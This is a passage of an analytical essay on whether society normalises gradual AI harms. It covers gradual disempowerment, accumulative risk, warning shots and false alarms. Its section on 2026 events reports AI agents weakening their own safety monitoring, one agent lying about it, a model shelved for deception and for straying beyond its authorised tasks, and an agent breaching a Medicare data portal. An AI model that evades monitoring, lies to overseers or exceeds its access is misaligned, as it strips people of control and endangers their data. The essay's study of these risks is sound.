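The argument depends mostly on its second step. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes, and on soldiers who might refuse an order, has a reason to keep people reasonably content. If it drew its revenue from AI companies and policed the streets with machines, it would have less reason to do so, even if elections continued. Each change along the way could look like ordinary progress, and any company or country that held back would risk falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring these changes, for instance by tracking the share of economic output that comes from AI.

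Public alarm might not be enough to stop this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the problem to institutions rather than to what people pay attention to. Each time an AI system makes a decision for officials, they lose some of the expertise they would need to overrule it. People could keep their votes and formal authority but lose real power. By then, worried officials might no longer know how to take the work back.

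*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller disruptions weaken society, until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse. In the paper's example, a scenario set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

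We can already compare the part about deepfakes with events. Synthetic content has multiplied, but nobody has shown that it has wrecked public debate. This doesn't refute a scenario set in 2040, but it means that a technology's spread is poor evidence that the damage will follow.

Harms may also make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause several distinct harms whose combined effect is much larger than their sum. Suppose disinformation and cyberattacks would each do 10 units of damage alone, but 50 together, because people who lose power in a cyberattack can't tell which emergency instructions are real. Adding the results of separate studies would give a total of only 20. Almost all the evidence on slop, persuasion and bots comes from studying one harm at a time, so it could miss an effect like this. Bales claims only that a catastrophe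 from combined harms is plausible enough to study, and sets aside the ways AI might strengthen defences.

### Would nobody fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and come into conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist, because people act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A widely believed warning about AI could likewise change the outcome it predicts.

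The record shows both acceptance and delayed opposition. Alarm about bots gave way to product marketing, while governments did little about sexual deepfakes for seven years before passing strict laws. Whether Kulveit's argument holds up against Jedlička's objection therefore depends on whether people would organise while they still had the power to change course. A seven-year delay may still leave time to ban an app, but by then it may be too late to regain influence over an economy that no longer needs human workers.

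### Harm that no single conversation reveals

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why people who worry about AI might still overlook a slow harm. They argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". For example, someone might ask a chatbot every week whether a quarrel proves that a friend can't be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic and reasonable, yet together they could leave the person unable to consider any other explanation.

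Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms are harder to see:

- A dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record.
- If a person becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, or the loneliness may have led to the chatbot.
- Researchers have to choose which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

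They don't claim that repeated use is generally harmful. They cite a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot and conversation people were assigned made no significant difference to their wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been worse off to begin with.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to leave people holding false beliefs, making value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At a rate of one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 100,000 such conversations daily.

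More worryingly, among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who submit ratings may also have changed. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People who enjoy something that is bad for them won't complain about it, and a company that trains its chatbot on their ratings may produce more of it. The study measured potential and mostly couldn't observe what happened afterwards, although some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

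Nobody has yet followed people long enough to settle the matter. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled studies of repeated chatbot use, the longest of which lasted 12 weeks. But in Moore and colleagues' weather study, people took years to revise their idea of what was normal.

### Time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see slow change as a protection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, developing products, and changing how people and organisations work. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5%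 of working hours.

This delay gives people time to find mistakes while the stakes are low. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner had asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be taken out of use for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the slow harms on Kasirzadeh's list are serious, but think they are unlikely to be existential. Their main remedy is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they should have made clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

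Spam is the best support in the record for Kapoor and Narayanan's position, although the filters that contain it need constant upkeep. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' efforts on resilience "underwhelming" in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Governments can waste the time that gradual change gives them to prepare.

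The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster progress, disputes the speed limits in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the boldest users set the pace, not cautious hospitals and courts. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't contradict the ones on working hours, because people can use a tool occasionally without depending on it. The group's stronger point is that a change can be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and still be too fast.

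OpenAI has justified releasing its models with a similar argument for gradual change. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, would give the public and institutions time to understand AI and respond. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. It went further in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), saying that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasoned that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

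The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, hosts *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response points out that forecasters usually call progress "continuous" if it follows the existing trend, even if that trend is very steep. It also argues that OpenAI's plan depends on unproven assumptions, which the company should have to prove.

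OpenAI's argument for slow release holds only if somebody measures the effects of each system and is willing to act on the results before the next one arrives. OpenAI had already stopped tracking persuasion as a risk when the best experiments on it came out.

### Would a warning shot help?

If a catastrophe came as a single abrupt event, people would have no chance to get used to it or learn from it. The record of gradual harms would then be relevant only to the period before it. Many people hope for a "warning shot", a visible but limited disaster that could prompt action before a worse one.

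In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, doubted that a warning shot would help much. He pointed to Covid-19, which had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Such a ban should have been easier than stopping dangerous AI work, because public money pays for much of the research and few companies profit from it.

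The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, so people could disagree about what it was a warning against. In May 2025 the US government did pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The pause came five years after the pandemic began and fell short of a ban, so it still supports a milder version of Soares's view.

Other shocks have led to quicker action. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new limits on trading. They also mention the public backlash that held back nuclear power in many countries. But the response to a shock can be poorly aimed or later narrowed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information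 online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose broad restrictions, treat the first draft as an overreaction.

The AI harms that led to new rules were mostly ones with visible victims. An AI agent that deceived its testers without injuring anyone would therefore be less likely to bring action than a small disaster with a clear cause and an obvious remedy, even if the deception were a much better warning of a future catastrophe. Action taken after the disaster might address only the cause of that disaster.

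### Do false alarms discredit later warnings?

The evidence on false alarms comes mostly from outside AI, and it is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. People were poor at guessing how often their local warnings had been wrong. Survey answers may differ from what people do during a warning, which could explain the conflict.

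A tornado warning is also much easier to check than a warning about AI. People know within the hour whether the tornado came, but a prediction about public trust may stay unresolved for decades.

The feared wave of deepfakes didn't decide the 2024 elections, but Americans still seem to listen to warnings about AI in general. Pew's surveys show no fall in concern after the elections, though new reasons to worry may have kept it up.

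The clearest sign of lost credibility comes from inside the industry. OpenAI's 2025 account of its gradual release of models described the decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports his concern that the new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible proof of immediate danger. So a false alarm became an argument against caution, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it changed a decision. The mistake about GPT-2 is also weak evidence about the dangers of a system that can act on its own for hours.

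### Three cases and a formula

A simple calculation shows how little the record can predict by counting. Laplace's rule of succession, named after an 18th-century French mathematician, estimates the chance that something will happen again when past cases are the only evidence. If it happened in *s* of *n* cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a short run of identical results from implying certainty. If people came to accept all three of the main feared harms, the chance that they will accept the next one is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 4/5. Including sexual deepfakes and chatbots used by children, which people did not accept, lowers the chance to (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 4/7. Other reasonable ways of counting lower it further.

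| Which cases count | Accepted | Total | Chance for the next harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three main fears | 3 | 3 | 4/5 (80%) |
| Those three and the two counter-cases | 3 | 5 | 4/7 (57%) |
| The three main fears as a single case, plus the two | 1 | 3 | 2/5 (40%) |
| Only the two counter-cases | 0 | 2 | 1/4 (25%) |

The third row makes sense because the rule assumes the cases are independent, and the three main fears are not. The same few companies built much of the technology in the same years, and the quiet end to the 2024 elections calmed fears about both deepfakes and persuasion. The last row leaves out the three main fears because nobody has shown that the feared harms do serious damage, and a harm has to persist before people can accept it.

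The cases aren't a fair sample either. The three main fears stand out because alarm about them seemed to fade, and the other two because it didn't. Alarm may have faded for a very different proportion of all AI harms, but there is no complete list to sample from.

Even with a large and fair sample, there is a deeper problem: the formula treats the next risk as another case of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to estimate a probability. They are criticizing people who estimate the probability of catastrophe, but the argument applies equally to anyone who infers from harmless slop that a more powerful AI will also turn out fine.

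### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 are a better test than counting because they concern the larger risks directly. Some look like normalization. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The company still opened its Dots agents to more subscribers in December. But publishing the cases isn't itself a sign of complacency, since a company that had stopped caring could have kept quiet.

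Anthropic's safety framework had committed it since 2023 to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A promise to stop alone has a weakness, since competitors can carry on, but Anthropic's was one of the few rules that could have halted a leading company without a new law. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

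Other events point the opposite way. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. With GPT-2, OpenAI had worried about what people might do with the model. This time the problem was the model's own behaviour, and holding it back had a commercial cost. The decision delayed the product line but didn't halt it, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

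Calls to slow down also became louder and came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and won support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require:

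- risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei still opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

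Jedlička expected this kind of open conflict, and it doesn't look like a society drifting quietly into acceptance. But attention did not lead to firmer rules. Anthropic gave up a binding promise in February, and by early December the laws that might replace it were still proposals. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) contains the same tension. It supports an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. It also lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, and predicts that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The two aims are compatible if everyone slows down together, but until then OpenAI is pursuing development that it might later need to slow.

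### Did the incidents change what companies do?

At least one set of failures led a company to pause access to a model and add safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests, improved the model's training, gave users more control and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Gradual release is supposed to work this way, and this example is also a partial answer to trajectory neglect, at least for agents.

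The changes didn't end the problem. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of the safeguards it had strengthened in July. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

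It is harder to show that publishing incidents changed anything. OpenAI made its July improvements before it told the public about the failures, so publication can't have caused them. Publicity had a clearer effect in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal there in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government began planning tougher rules.

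The number of published cases also can't show whether agents are becoming safer. Suppose a company reports 10 incidents in one month and 10 again six months later, when its agents are doing five times as much work. The rate per task has fallen by 80%, but the public faces as many incidents as before. OpenAI would need to publish how much its agents are used and how it looks for incidents before anyone could work out a trend.

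Older industries don't leave incident reporting to the company involved. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine of them, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that a single reporting system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. In American aviation, NASA, which has no power over airlines, collects confidential reports of errors and near misses, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted requirements to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, and the EU's had not yet taken effect.

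An outside investigator could also check whether OpenAI was learning or gradually normalizing deviance when it restored access to its long-running model. OpenAI's own summary isn't enough to determine this.

### Which larger risks resemble the accepted cases?

The harms that people have worried about least tend to have no obvious victims, cause no sudden disaster and come from something many people want. Larger risks can be compared on the same three points.

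| Larger risk | Obvious victims | Sudden event | Many people want the cause | Resembles the accepted cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on AI for personal judgements | Few | No | Yes | Closely |
| Officials hand decisions to AI and lose the skill to overrule it | Few at first | No | Yes | Closely |
| People stop trusting genuine evidence | Rarely | No | No | Partly |
| AI replaces most human work | Yes | Perhaps | Some do | Partly |
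| Agents exceed their instructions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, they want the agents | Partly |
| AI helps someone cause a pandemic or cripple a power grid | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |
| AI seizes control abruptly | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |

The theory of gradual disempowerment fits the record least well on job losses. People who lose their jobs know it, can vote and have often organised before, and most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so opposition is likely. The theory fits much better when a civil servant accepts an AI recommendation because it is usually right, or a voter lets a chatbot summarise the candidates. In these cases nobody is visibly hurt, and the civil servant or voter saves time.

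The sudden risks are so unlike the accepted cases that the record can't be used to predict whether people would respond well to them. It only provides a reason not to wait for one to happen. A pandemic would certainly hold people's attention, but not until many had died.

Even the larger risks that most resemble slop and bots would be harder to reverse. Google could penalise link spam after years of it, and the EU could ban nudifier apps long after they had spread, because both still had the power to act. A slow loss of human control could remove that power, so responding as late as people did to sexual deepfakes might have no effect.
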